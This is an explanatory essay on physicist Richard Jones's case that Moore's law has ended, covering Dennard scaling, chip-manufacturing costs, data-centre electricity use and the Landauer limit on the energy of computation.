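# Richard Jones on the end of Moore's law and the physical limits of computing

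## What Moore's law means and how the shrinking of transistors slowed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965, and for roughly fifty years the industry kept close enough to it that steadily cheaper and faster computers came to seem inevitable. Richard Jones, a British physicist, has argued since 2017 that the exponential growth of computing power was temporary because it depended on particular physical conditions, the most important of which no longer hold. He argues that people who assume the growth will continue have not looked hard enough at how chips work.

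Jones did his own research on polymers, mainly on how these long-chain molecules behave at surfaces and in very thin films. He worked at Sheffield from 1998, moved to Manchester in 2020 and retired in September 2025, as he recounts in *About Richard Jones*. He is the author of *Soft Machines*, a book on nanotechnology that shares its name with his blog, and of a free e-book, *Against Transhumanism*, which attacks the hope that technology will soon free people from their biological limits. (Nikola Danaylov, who does not share that verdict, interviewed him for *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* (2016) and still agreed with him on a good many specifics.)

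Jones makes his case about computing in five pieces on the blog. *Economics after Moore's Law* (2017) covers the history, and *Technological innovation in the linear age* (January 2018) covers the growth rates. *Eroom's law strikes again*, on the research effort behind each improvement, appeared around the end of 2018, judging by the post just before it, which mentions Paul Romer's Nobel prize of that year. *What should the UK do about semiconductors?*, a series on British policy, came out in March 2023, and *Moore's Law, past and future* followed in 2025.

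### Three things people mean by the law

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch. In modern chips, it has a silicon channel with a contact at each end, a thin insulating layer over the channel, and an electrode called the gate on top of the insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that either lets current through the channel or blocks it. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of these switches and the wiring between them.

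Almost all chips pair their transistors in an arrangement called CMOS (complementary metal oxide semiconductor). One transistor in each pair conducts when the gate voltage is high, and the other conducts when it is low. Since one of the two is always off, hardly any current flows between switches, and the circuit uses power mostly when it switches. Jones uses "the end of Moore's law" to mean the end of progress in CMOS, and he leaves open that some other way of computing might do better.

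People use "Moore's law" to mean different things. Moore joked, in a remark that opens the Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that it had come to mean nearly anything in the chip industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. Jones's 2025 essay sorts the uses into three groups.

In its strict sense, Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. Jones regards it as a self-fulfilling prophecy more than a law. Each new generation of chips needed new optics, chemicals and machines from dozens of independent firms, which had to begin their research years before anyone would buy the results. From the 1990s, an industry document called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what everyone would need and when, and its schedule came true because firms planned around it.

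People also use "Moore's law" more loosely to mean the growth of computing power and the fall in its price. Most loosely, they use it for the idea that technology as a whole is accelerating, perhaps towards a singularity, a predicted point at which self-reinforcing progress, usually through AI, becomes extremely fast.

Jones judges each use differently. He writes that the strict law has run its course, but he calls it "more arguable" whether computing power is still growing exponentially. He thinks the third use is unhelpful because technology is not one thing that improves at one rate. At any time some technologies are speeding up, some are stuck and a few are going backwards. Growth in computing power slowed around 2004, even though transistors went on shrinking for more than a decade afterwards.

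### Dennard scaling, and why heat ended it

The smallest features on Intel's 8080 chip of 1974, which helped to launch the personal computer, measured 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). By 2000 the transistors of the Pentium 4 were more than thirty times smaller in each direction, so about 900 of them fitted in the space of one. More transistors make a chip more capable, but each gives off heat when it switches, and a chip with 900 times as many in the same area would have overheated if nothing else had changed. The Pentium 4 avoided this because of a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974.

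Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) works through the physics. The usual step from one generation of chips to the next was a shrink of about 30%, and it went like this:

- The length and width of the channel and the thickness of the insulator all fall to 0.7 of what they were. Each transistor then takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit.
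- The operating voltage falls to 0.7 as well. The insulator is thinner by the same proportion, so the field across it stays the same and the switch still works.
- The gate's capacitance, meaning the charge it must take on for each volt, also falls to 0.7. A gate with less charge to move can switch faster, and the clock that paces the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- The power a transistor uses is roughly its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. That comes to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half.

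When twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half the power, the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre. Chip makers could therefore double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. This combination was behind what Jones calls the golden age of microprocessors.

The weak point was the voltage, which engineers found hard to reduce much below one volt. Once the insulator was less than about seven atoms thick, current also leaked through it. If the voltage can't fall further, the same formula gives a very different result.

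| Effect of one 30% shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stuck, clock speeds up | Voltage stuck, clock held still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

In the middle column, heat quadruples over two generations. Cooling can't keep up with that growth for long, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. Even then, as the last column shows, heat rises slowly unless they find ways to reduce it elsewhere. According to a figure caption from a standard textbook (the University at Buffalo hosts the figures), clock rates rose almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003 and less than 2% a year afterwards. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also attributed the slowdown to power use, which was already so high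 that a faster clock no longer made economic sense.

Sources differ slightly on the date. Jones puts the break at about 2004, the textbook's curve bends in 2003, and Shape of Code puts the end of the scaling in 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising altogether. Probably none of them is wrong, because the fall in voltage slowed gradually. Shape of Code's fitted lines also seem to show a slowdown rather than a sudden stop, with the energy a transistor uses each time it switches falling by about 40% a year at first and then by about 20%.

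### How much slower computers improved

To show the effect on computing power, Jones uses a chart from the same textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson's *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*. It shows how microprocessors perform on a standard set of test programs, the SPEC integer benchmarks, relative to a 1978 minicomputer. By the end of the chart, a high-end processor has nearly 50,000 times the performance of that machine, at perhaps 0.25% of the price. Jones's 2018 post omits the years from 2011 to 2015, so the rate of about 12% for that period comes from Simon Fraser University lecture slides. The waiting times below are calculated from the growth rates, with compounding.

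| Period | Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 11 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | 20 years |
| from 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | 67 years |

Seventeen years at 52% multiply performance about 1,200 times. (The 2025 essay describes the period more loosely, as 50% a year with a doubling every two years. Those two figures don't quite agree, since 50% a year doubles in 1.7 years, but either gives a thousandfold gain over two decades.)

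Jones cares most about the last column because it matters for planning. In the 1990s, an entrepreneur whose product needed ten times more computing power than anyone could buy could reasonably tell investors to wait about five years. At 3.5% annual growth, the wait would be longer than a career. Jones doubts that the industry will achieve even the twenty-year doubling.

Heat explains only the first of these slowdowns. When clock speeds stopped rising, designers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip to do more things at once. This helps only as far as a program can be split up. If a tenth of its work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can run it more than ten times faster. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which Hennessy's lecture slides give as the reason the easy gains from extra cores ran out. The change hurt software written for one fast core. Jones cites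 Neil Thompson's estimate that firms unable to adapt their programs suffered a permanent productivity loss of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

The slowdown around 2004 is well supported. Jones's 2017 essay has a separate chart, based on a different benchmark that tests arithmetic with decimal fractions, and its growth rate drops at the same point. The later rates are less certain. When Jones replotted the textbook's data for *Eroom's law strikes again*, he drew a line of 9% a year for 2011–2014, whereas the lecture slides give 12%. The 3.5% rate "since 2015" had already appeared in a post of January 2018, so it covers three years at most. Hennessy and Patterson (2018), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, gave a similar figure, 3%, for the previous year alone. It would be rash to project sixty-seven years ahead from such short periods, though in *Computational Challenges on the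 Road to AGI*, a talk of January 2026, Hennessy described ordinary processors' performance as flat since about 2012.

A bigger limitation is that the chart covers only general-purpose processors, the kind that run a laptop's operating system, and Hennessy's slides label it as the performance of a single core. A chip with dozens of cores can do far more work in total than the curve suggests if the job splits up well. The chart also leaves out graphics processors, which do most of the computing for AI and have improved in other ways. The textbook's curve is strong evidence that one golden age ended, but it can't show whether Moore's law still holds in Jones's second sense, and by 2025 he had stopped writing as if it could.

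### New shapes for a smaller switch

After 2004, smaller transistors brought little extra speed, but chip makers still wanted more of them on each chip. To keep shrinking transistors, they had to change first the materials and then the shape. In 2007 they replaced the leaky gate insulator with compounds such as hafnium oxide. This let them keep using the flat transistor for a few more years. Its channel lies in the surface of the silicon, with the gate on top.

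Eventually the flat design could not be shrunk any further. Intel was the first manufacturer to make the channel stand up from the surface like a fin, with the gate covering its sides, in chips it announced in 2011 and sold from 2012. Its rivals followed a few years later. This "finFET" takes up less area on the chip, and because the gate acts on the channel from more than one side, it can still shut off the current in a very small device. In the next design, the gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of tiny wires, each completely surrounded by the gate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was introducing this design in 2025, with the generation it calls "2 nm".

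Smaller transistors were also harder to print. Manufacturers make circuit patterns by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the wavelength of the light ultimately limits how fine the pattern can be. Through the 2010s they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) to print features much smaller than that. For the "5 nm" generation of 2020 they moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This light comes from a metal plasma, and only mirrors can focus it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines, which cost more than $100 million each.

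### What the node names hide

Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, is named after a length, such as "5 nm" or "2 nm". In flat transistors, that length had a stable relation to the length of the gate, but this ended with the finFET. Jones now regards the names as purely a marketing device, used because a smaller number sounds better. Taken literally, they would imply that a "2 nm" chip holds more than six times as many transistors per unit area as a "5 nm" one, because density is inversely proportional to the square of the length.

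So Jones made his own measure for the 2025 essay, using two distances that still describe the chip. The metal pitch is the smallest spacing between neighbouring wires, and the contacted gate pitch is the spacing from one transistor's gate to the next. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. He plotted this footprint for every node since 1994, with data from a Stanford laboratory for the years to 2014 and from successive industry roadmaps after that.

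The first five nodes, up to 2002, fall on a straight line on Jones's logarithmic scale, with density doubling every 2.2 years. Shape of Code counted transistors in microprocessors since 1970 and found a doubling every two years, so the footprint seems a fair stand-in for Moore's law in its classic period. The last three generations of flat transistor, to 2009, fall slightly behind the line. FinFETs then keep the trend going for another decade or so. After 2020 the curve flattens, and the "2 nm" node confirms this. Jones comments that "exponential growth with an increasing time constant isn't exponential any more." At the old pace, density would have risen nearly fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

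This is the best evidence in Jones's case for the end of the strict law, and it fits his earlier forecast. In 2017 he predicted that existing methods, with EUV and more use of the third dimension, would allow another few cycles of shrinking, and guessed that they would reach their end point within perhaps a decade. Others in the field now hold much the same view. Dan Hutcheson, a chip analyst who says he championed Moore's law for more than forty years, pronounced it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), although his reason was the rising cost of each wafer. Hennessy said in a January 2026 talk that the time between nodes is lengthening. He added that SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip as the processor, is shrinking even more slowly than the logic circuits, a detail missing from Jones's plot. A chip that needs a lot of SRAM therefore gains less from a new node than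 the transistor footprint would suggest.

Jones measures a transistor's footprint, however, while Moore counted transistors per chip. The two went together as long as all transistors lay side by side on the silicon. If manufacturers learn to stack transistors, the count can rise while the footprint stays the same.

### After "2 nm"

Jones wrote in 2017 that there would be no more roadmaps after the last International Technology Roadmap, in 2015. He was wrong, because the engineers' association IEEE took over the job with an International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, and he relies on its 2023 edition in his 2025 essay. That edition has one more round of gate-all-around transistors after "2 nm", followed in 2031 by the complementary FET, or CFET, which puts the two transistors of a CMOS pair one above the other and so roughly doubles the density. From then on the roadmap has no further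 reduction in dimensions, so any increase in density has to come from building more tiers of circuits on top of the first.

The near-term part of this plan looks sound enough. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC presented its "2 nm" process at the industry's main device conference in December 2024, where researchers also showed progress on CFETs. But a panel of experts there judged that the field was still moving too slowly to keep up with AI.

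If CFETs double transistor density in 2031 by stacking transistors in tiers, that would be one doubling in the six years after "2 nm", where Moore's law would have given nearly three. Each later doubling would require twice as many layers as the one before. Stacking also brings back the heat problem that ended Dennard scaling, because two layers of working transistors over the same patch of silicon produce up to twice the heat, which has to leave through the same surface. Hennessy lists cooling first among the obstacles to dense stacking, ahead of the connections between layers, reliability and yield (the share of finished chips that work). Elsewhere in the same talk, he says that building in three dimensions within a single chip isn't practical because of the processing steps.

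## Why each new generation of chips costs more to develop and make

Extra processing steps also cost money, and Jones thinks cost may stop transistors from shrinking before physics does. In 2017 he left open whether technical or economic problems would come first. He was firmest about cost in January 2018, when he wrote on Soft Machines that Moore's law would finally end because new generations of chips would cost too much for what they offered. In 2025 he blamed both technical and economic problems.

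### Factories, machines and the firms that can afford them

A chip factory, or fab, has few workers and an enormous amount of machinery. In a 2017 post on his blog, Soft Machines, Jones wrote that the most advanced fabs cost more than $10 billion and that single machines were approaching $100 million. In a later post, he wrote that by 2023 an EUV machine could cost $150 million, and that TSMC had reportedly invested $60 billion in its facilities for the "5 nm" and "3 nm" generations and was also building a $40 billion plant in Arizona. These larger sums cover whole sets of facilities, so they can't be compared directly with the 2017 figure for a single fab. Mach
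ines are easier to compare, and the price of the most expensive ones rose by about half in six years.

Few companies can spend on this scale. In 2017 four could make leading-edge chips: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. (Nvidia and many other well-known chip companies only design chips and pay one of the manufacturers to make them.) GlobalFoundries then gave up on the "7 nm" generation, which left three. In his Soft Machines post on Eroom's law, Jones took the falling number of manufacturers as the first sign that companies would stop investing.

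The same three firms were still competing in 2026, but TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. During the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that customers can't easily switch chip makers, because learning a new process, testing designs on it and building up production takes about five years.

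### Why cheap old chips could hold back new ones

Most of the cost of making a chip is the cost of the factory, spread over everything the factory produces. Suppose a $10 billion factory processes 600,000 wafers a year (a wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips), and its owner writes off the investment over five years. The price of each wafer then has to include about $3,300 to recover the investment. By the sixth year the investment has been recovered, so the owner can cut the price by that amount without losing any profit.

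Jones expected new generations of chips to become harder to sell as they cost more and improved less. They would also compete with chips from older fabs, which would stay open for longer and sell their chips cheaply enough for manufacturers to put a processor in every toaster. When a new chip was twice as good as the last one, customers would buy it even if the old one became much cheaper, but if it is only a tenth better, they may well choose the old one at a large discount. Low prices also discourage newcomers from making older kinds of chip, as Jones pointed out on Soft Machines in 2023, because a new fab has to recover its costs and its established rivals don't.

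The reasoning holds if the owners of old fabs compete on price, but so far they have had little need to. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, a Chinese article from August 2026, says TSMC had kept its prices for the much older "12", "16" and "28 nm" processes unchanged for three years and now planned to raise them. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* gives a similar account, citing sources who spoke to Nikkei Asia. Jones expected prices to collapse, but these reports describe steady prices followed by a planned increase. They don't quite refute him, because he was writing about the price of processors, and TSMC itself says demand for ordinary chips from its older processes is not that strong.

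TSMC is also converting some paid-off "5 nm" machines to make "3 nm" chips, which are in short supply. TechSoda reports that the company will have written off its "3 nm" investment by late 2026 and expects higher profit margins as a result. If TSMC keeps the savings as profit and invests it in new fabs, its old fabs help pay for the new ones, which is nearly the reverse of the squeeze.

### Eroom's law and the cost of a doubling

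For decades, the number of new drugs produced by a given amount of research spending fell exponentially. Jack Scannell, an analyst of the drug industry, called this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Jones argues that it also applies to the research behind Moore's law.

Richard Jones starts from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that worldwide research effort on chips had risen 18-fold since 1971, while transistor density had kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Each unit of research was therefore contributing about an eighteenth as much to growth as it had in 1971. Over some 45 years, an 18-fold rise is between 6% and 7% a year, or a doubling about every eleven years.

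Richard Jones thinks the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues were broadly right that research productivity is falling, but that they measured the wrong output. They used the number of transistors on a chip, but users care about how much computing it does, and growth in that slowed after 2004. If research spending rises while computing performance grows more slowly, research productivity must be falling faster than they found.

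To estimate how much faster, Jones took two series from their data, Intel's own research spending and a broader world figure that includes the firms that make chip-making equipment, and corrected both for inflation. He then compared them with the growth of processor performance to find what each doubling cost. In effect, the sum is:

cost of one doubling = research spending per year × years needed to double performance

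On this measure, the cost rises by about 18% a year for both Intel and the industry. At that rate it doubles every 4.2 years and grows 27-fold in two decades. Jones attributes a small part of the rise to researchers' pay, which goes up with wages elsewhere, whatever the researchers achieve. He attributes the rest to diminishing returns, because chip technology is already so refined that each further improvement takes more work.

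Jones projected that the next doubling would cost more than $100 billion. Intel spent $12 billion on research in 2015, which he notes was only a little less than the British government's whole research budget. If performance grows by 9% a year, the rate he drew for 2011–2014, it takes eight years to double, and Intel alone would spend about $97 billion in that time at its 2015 level of spending. That is close to Jones's figure, although he doesn't say whether he means Intel or the whole industry. The same calculation gives $73 billion with 12% growth and more than $240 billion with 3.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knows well for the years after 2011.

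Jones calls the calculation "a bit crude" because he used each year's figures without smoothing them. A bigger problem is probably that the spending covers research on many kinds of chips, while the performance figures cover only general-purpose processors. Money spent on graphics chips, memory or phones that use less power therefore counts as a cost but shows no benefit. Kressel makes a broader version of this objection in an essay on the OECD's website, arguing that although transistors are reaching their physical limits, fears that computing power will stagnate are premature because other kinds of innovation continue. The cost of a doubling is therefore likely to be rising by less than 18% a year. Only a very large correction would eliminate the rise, though, since Bloom and colleagues found a steep rise even for transistor density, which did keep growing.

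### Sales, research and the shared timetable

For a long time the industry could afford the rising cost because its income rose too. Until about 2000, chip sales grew exponentially and paid for exponentially growing research. The research produced much better computers, and people bought more of them. Jones calls this a virtuous circle. He points out that sales and research spending have both grown more slowly since 2000, and that improvements in processor performance began to slow soon afterwards. The timing fits his economic argument, but heat would have held back clock speeds around 2004 however much the industry had spent.

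The US government was the chip industry's main customer in its early days, buying more than half of its output. The first mass-produced computers to use integrated circuits guided Minuteman nuclear missiles. Jones wondered in 2017 whether governments would again pay for advanced fabs "in the teeth of pure economic logic", and to some extent they have. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion over five years to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. A government that wants a secure supply of chips can accept a poor financial return, which loosens the economic limit a little. But it can hardly remove that limit, because TSMC's capital spending in 2025 alone was $40.9 billion (TSMC, 2026), more than the Act set aside for all five years.

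The circle also depended on a common schedule, which the industry's shared roadmap provided. Jones thought the roadmap ended in 2015 mainly because so few leading manufacturers remained. The IEEE kept it going, but he may have been right that a public roadmap matters less with so few manufacturers. TSMC now says it needs five to seven years to develop a generation, build the capacity and reach full production. It plans that capacity directly with its equipment suppliers, its customers and their customers. Much of the coordination that Jones admired probably now takes place within one company's supply chain.

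### What happened to the forecast

Around the end of 2018 Jones wrote that companies would at some point stop investing, because better chips would no longer earn back the cost of the research, and that "we seem to be close to that point now". Since then manufacturers have brought the "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" generations into production. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about what it reportedly spent to equip itself for two generations. It also raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion.

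AI is the main reason for TSMC's larger budget, which the company attributed to demand from its customers, including a new market for AI agents. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that by October the company expected sales to grow 44% that year. The midpoint of the new budget is about 50% above what TSMC spent in 2025, so capital spending is growing only slightly faster than sales. In the second quarter, the company still kept 60% of its revenue as operating profit. The industry does not appear to have reached the limit of what it can afford.

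Jones's point about diminishing returns has held up much better. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, treats the law as a matter of cost, with one manufacturing technology making circuits steadily cheaper for half a century. According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, the cost of a transistor fell by more than 30% a year for fifty years, halving about every two years. Jones wrote in 2017 that this decline began to level off when finFETs arrived in 2011.

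Recent wafer prices suggest that the cost of a transistor has nearly stopped falling, although the figures come from press reports that disagree. In one version relayed by TrendForce, a "3 nm" wafer costs around $20,000 and a "2 nm" wafer at least $30,000, a jump of 50%. In another, "3 nm" wafers already sell for $25,000 to $27,000, so the increase is only 10–20%. The cost of a transistor is the price of the wafer divided by the number of transistors on it, so if the price rises by 15%, density has to rise by 15% to keep the cost the same. PhoneArena calculated that the 50% jump would have made transistors more expensive for the first time in a major change of generation, and that the smaller increase would not.

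The next generations look less likely to make transistors cheaper. TSMC expects A14, the full generation after "2 nm", to fit close to 20% more transistors on a chip. If an A14 wafer costs more than about $36,000, each transistor will cost more than on a $30,000 "2 nm" wafer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 for wafers of A16, which comes between the two, so the cost per transistor may rise even sooner. Hutcheson thinks it is already rising, because the cost of a given area of wafer is now growing faster than density.

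Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, however. TSMC's gross margin is about two-thirds, so customers pay roughly three times what its products cost to make. Some of the increase in prices reflects scarcity. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered will pay a further 10–15% in 2027, on top of a general rise of 5–10% for advanced processes. *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of increases by November. If AI demand weakened, some of these increases would probably go away, but the cost of developing and equipping a new generation would remain.

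Jones's formula helps to explain why the investment didn't stop. When each doubling costs more, a company can still pursue it by spreading the cost over more years and settling for smaller steps. That is roughly what has happened. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, about three years after "2 nm". At a gain of 20% every three years, density would take more than eleven years to double, compared with two under Moore's law. A14 will also run 10–15% faster at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. These gains are useful and in high demand, but small by the standards of the 1990s.

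Jones wrongly predicted when companies would stop investing. He expected buyers to lose interest once new chips stopped getting much better and cheaper, and he didn't foresee that some customers would want so many chips that they would pay more for each one. He may only have been early, depending on how long their spending can grow. If a doubling costs 18% more each year, research budgets have to grow by 18% a year just to keep the pace of improvement steady. Sales growth of 44% easily covers that, but no company can grow that fast for long. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then. He also told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts added together are not the truth. Because lead times are five to seven years, TSMC has to commit money to its next generations of chips long before it can find out how much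 customers will buy.

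## How much energy computing uses and how little physics requires

Jones thinks power already limits what computers can do, because today's chips use so much of it. But he also thinks the laws of physics would let computers use far less, which he called "one cause for optimism" on Soft Machines in 2017.

### Data centres bigger than Jones expected

After heat stopped processors from getting faster around 2004, people who needed more computing increasingly had to buy more processors. Two identical chips do twice the work of one but draw twice the power. Jones warned on Soft Machines in January 2018 that if the world kept building data centres with existing technology, they would soon use a significant fraction of its energy.

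In his 2017 post, Jones wrote that by 2030 one data centre would be using 2,000 million kilowatt-hours a year, a quarter of it for cooling. That averages 0.23 gigawatts (Jones rounds it to 0.2), a substantial part of a large power station's output. He thought computing was starting to resemble aluminium, which regions with cheap electricity make and export.

The largest sites passed that size years early. The research group Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. That is about six times the 170 megawatts or so that Jones's data centre would have needed without its cooling, and more than the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego uses on average.

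The comparison is a little unfair to Jones, because Epoch AI lists the power a site can draw, while he gave the energy it would use. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, forecasts that the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and have a power demand of 132 gigawatts. Those figures imply an average draw of only about half that demand. At half load, New Carlisle would still use three times what Jones expected. Microsoft plans to finish a site of about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028, and Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, mentions plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

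The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Gartner's estimate for the same year is 447 terawatt-hours. World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). By the IEA's figures, data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all energy, which is so far hardly the significant fraction Jones warned of.

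Forecasters disagree about how soon it might become one:

- Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the IEA's November figure as roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. In its earlier report the agency had projected 950, or about 3% of world demand.
- Gartner expects more than 1,200 by the same year.
- BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 by 2035, or 7% of world demand.

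These forecasts are fairly close together for this field. In late 2025 Van de Graaf found that the highest published estimate for 2030 was nearly seven times the lowest.

Power matters much more where data centres cluster. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and in 2022 the Irish grid operator stopped accepting new ones unless they generated their own power. A Gartner analyst says power supply now constrains AI capacity generally. Heat has also become an engineering problem again, this time for whole racks of servers rather than single chips. The IEA reports that AI servers packed in eleven times more power in 2025 than in 2020, and that by 2027 one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

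Jones's rule that electricity use rises in proportion to computing holds only if the efficiency of chips and software doesn't change, and it has improved. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and they gave it more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Jones was too pessimistic about efficiency, but he was right that efficiency gains would not stop total electricity use from rising.

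### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Jones's hopeful claim rests on the Landauer limit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, began asking around 1960 how little energy a computer could use, much as engineers a century earlier had asked how efficient a steam engine could be.

A memory cell that stores one bit holds either 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two different starting states lead to the same final state. The basic laws of motion don't allow this in a complete physical system, whose earlier states can always, in principle, be worked out from its current one. Any trace of the old value that is no longer in the cell must therefore have passed into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

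Charles Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, illustrate this with a rubber ball. A ball dropped from two metres bounces higher than one dropped from one metre, so without friction an observer could always tell the height from which a ball had been dropped. With friction, both balls end up still on the floor, and the only record of the difference is a little extra warmth.

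The size of the limit follows in three steps:

1. Physicists measure the number of states something might be in by its entropy, which for N equally likely states is k ln N. (Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.) Erasing a bit takes the cell from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2.
2. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
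3. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by some amount takes T times that amount of heat. Erasing one bit therefore gives off at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At this rate, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase more than 300 billion billion bits.

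Writing on Soft Machines in 2023, Jones described the limit as applying to "the energy cost of a single logical operation". This isn't quite right, because the limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so it has no minimum energy use. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it gives 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. With random inputs, it loses about 1.2 bits on average. Ordinary computers are full of such gates, so Jones's version gives about the right number for them, but it leaves out a way to avoid the limit, which is to use only operations that lose no information.

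### Computing without erasing

Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer never has to throw information away during a calculation. One way to build such a computer is with the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged. If it is 0, the other two also pass through unchanged, and if it is 1, they swap. Anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs, and combinations of these gates can carry out any logic a computer needs.

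The machine fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would use as much energy as it had saved. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value.

A reversible computer has no minimum energy per calculation, so Landauer's limit is not an absolute floor, but the machine has to run slowly. In the mechanical model that Bennett and Landauer describe, friction is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the energy lost. Correcting errors also uses energy, because it means discarding the wrong value, and discarding information gives off heat. Reversible computing isn't ready for use in data centres. Few people are trying to build reversible computers, and Jacob Cannell, a blogger who has written at length about the efficiency of brains and chips, says that engineers don't even agree that the idea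 is viable in practice.

### How large the gap is

Jones wrote in 2023 that current technology uses more than 1,000 times the minimum energy that physics requires. A thousandfold improvement would transform computing, but it amounts to only about ten doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, as transistor density once did, that would take about twenty years, compared with the fifty that Moore's law lasted.

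Other estimates are far larger. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, base their estimate on arithmetic operations instead of single switches. They estimate that today's chips do about 10¹³ calculations per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At Landauer's limit, a joule would then be enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, about three million times as many as now. They summarise this as about six orders of magnitude, of which chips of the present kind could achieve about two, based on an Epoch AI estimate of a 200-fold improvement.

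In *The physics of novel computation*, a survey for Physics World, Perkowitz puts the energy of one switching event in a modern chip in the range of femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules). One femtojoule is about 350,000 times the Landauer limit.

| Estimate | Room for improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, CMOS against the Landauer limit | more than 1,000 times | more than 10 |
| Perkowitz, one femtojoule per switch against the limit | about 350,000 times | about 18 |
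| Davidson and colleagues, AI arithmetic against the limit | about 3 million times | about 21 |
| Davidson and colleagues, what chips of the present kind could still gain | about 200 times | between 7 and 8 |

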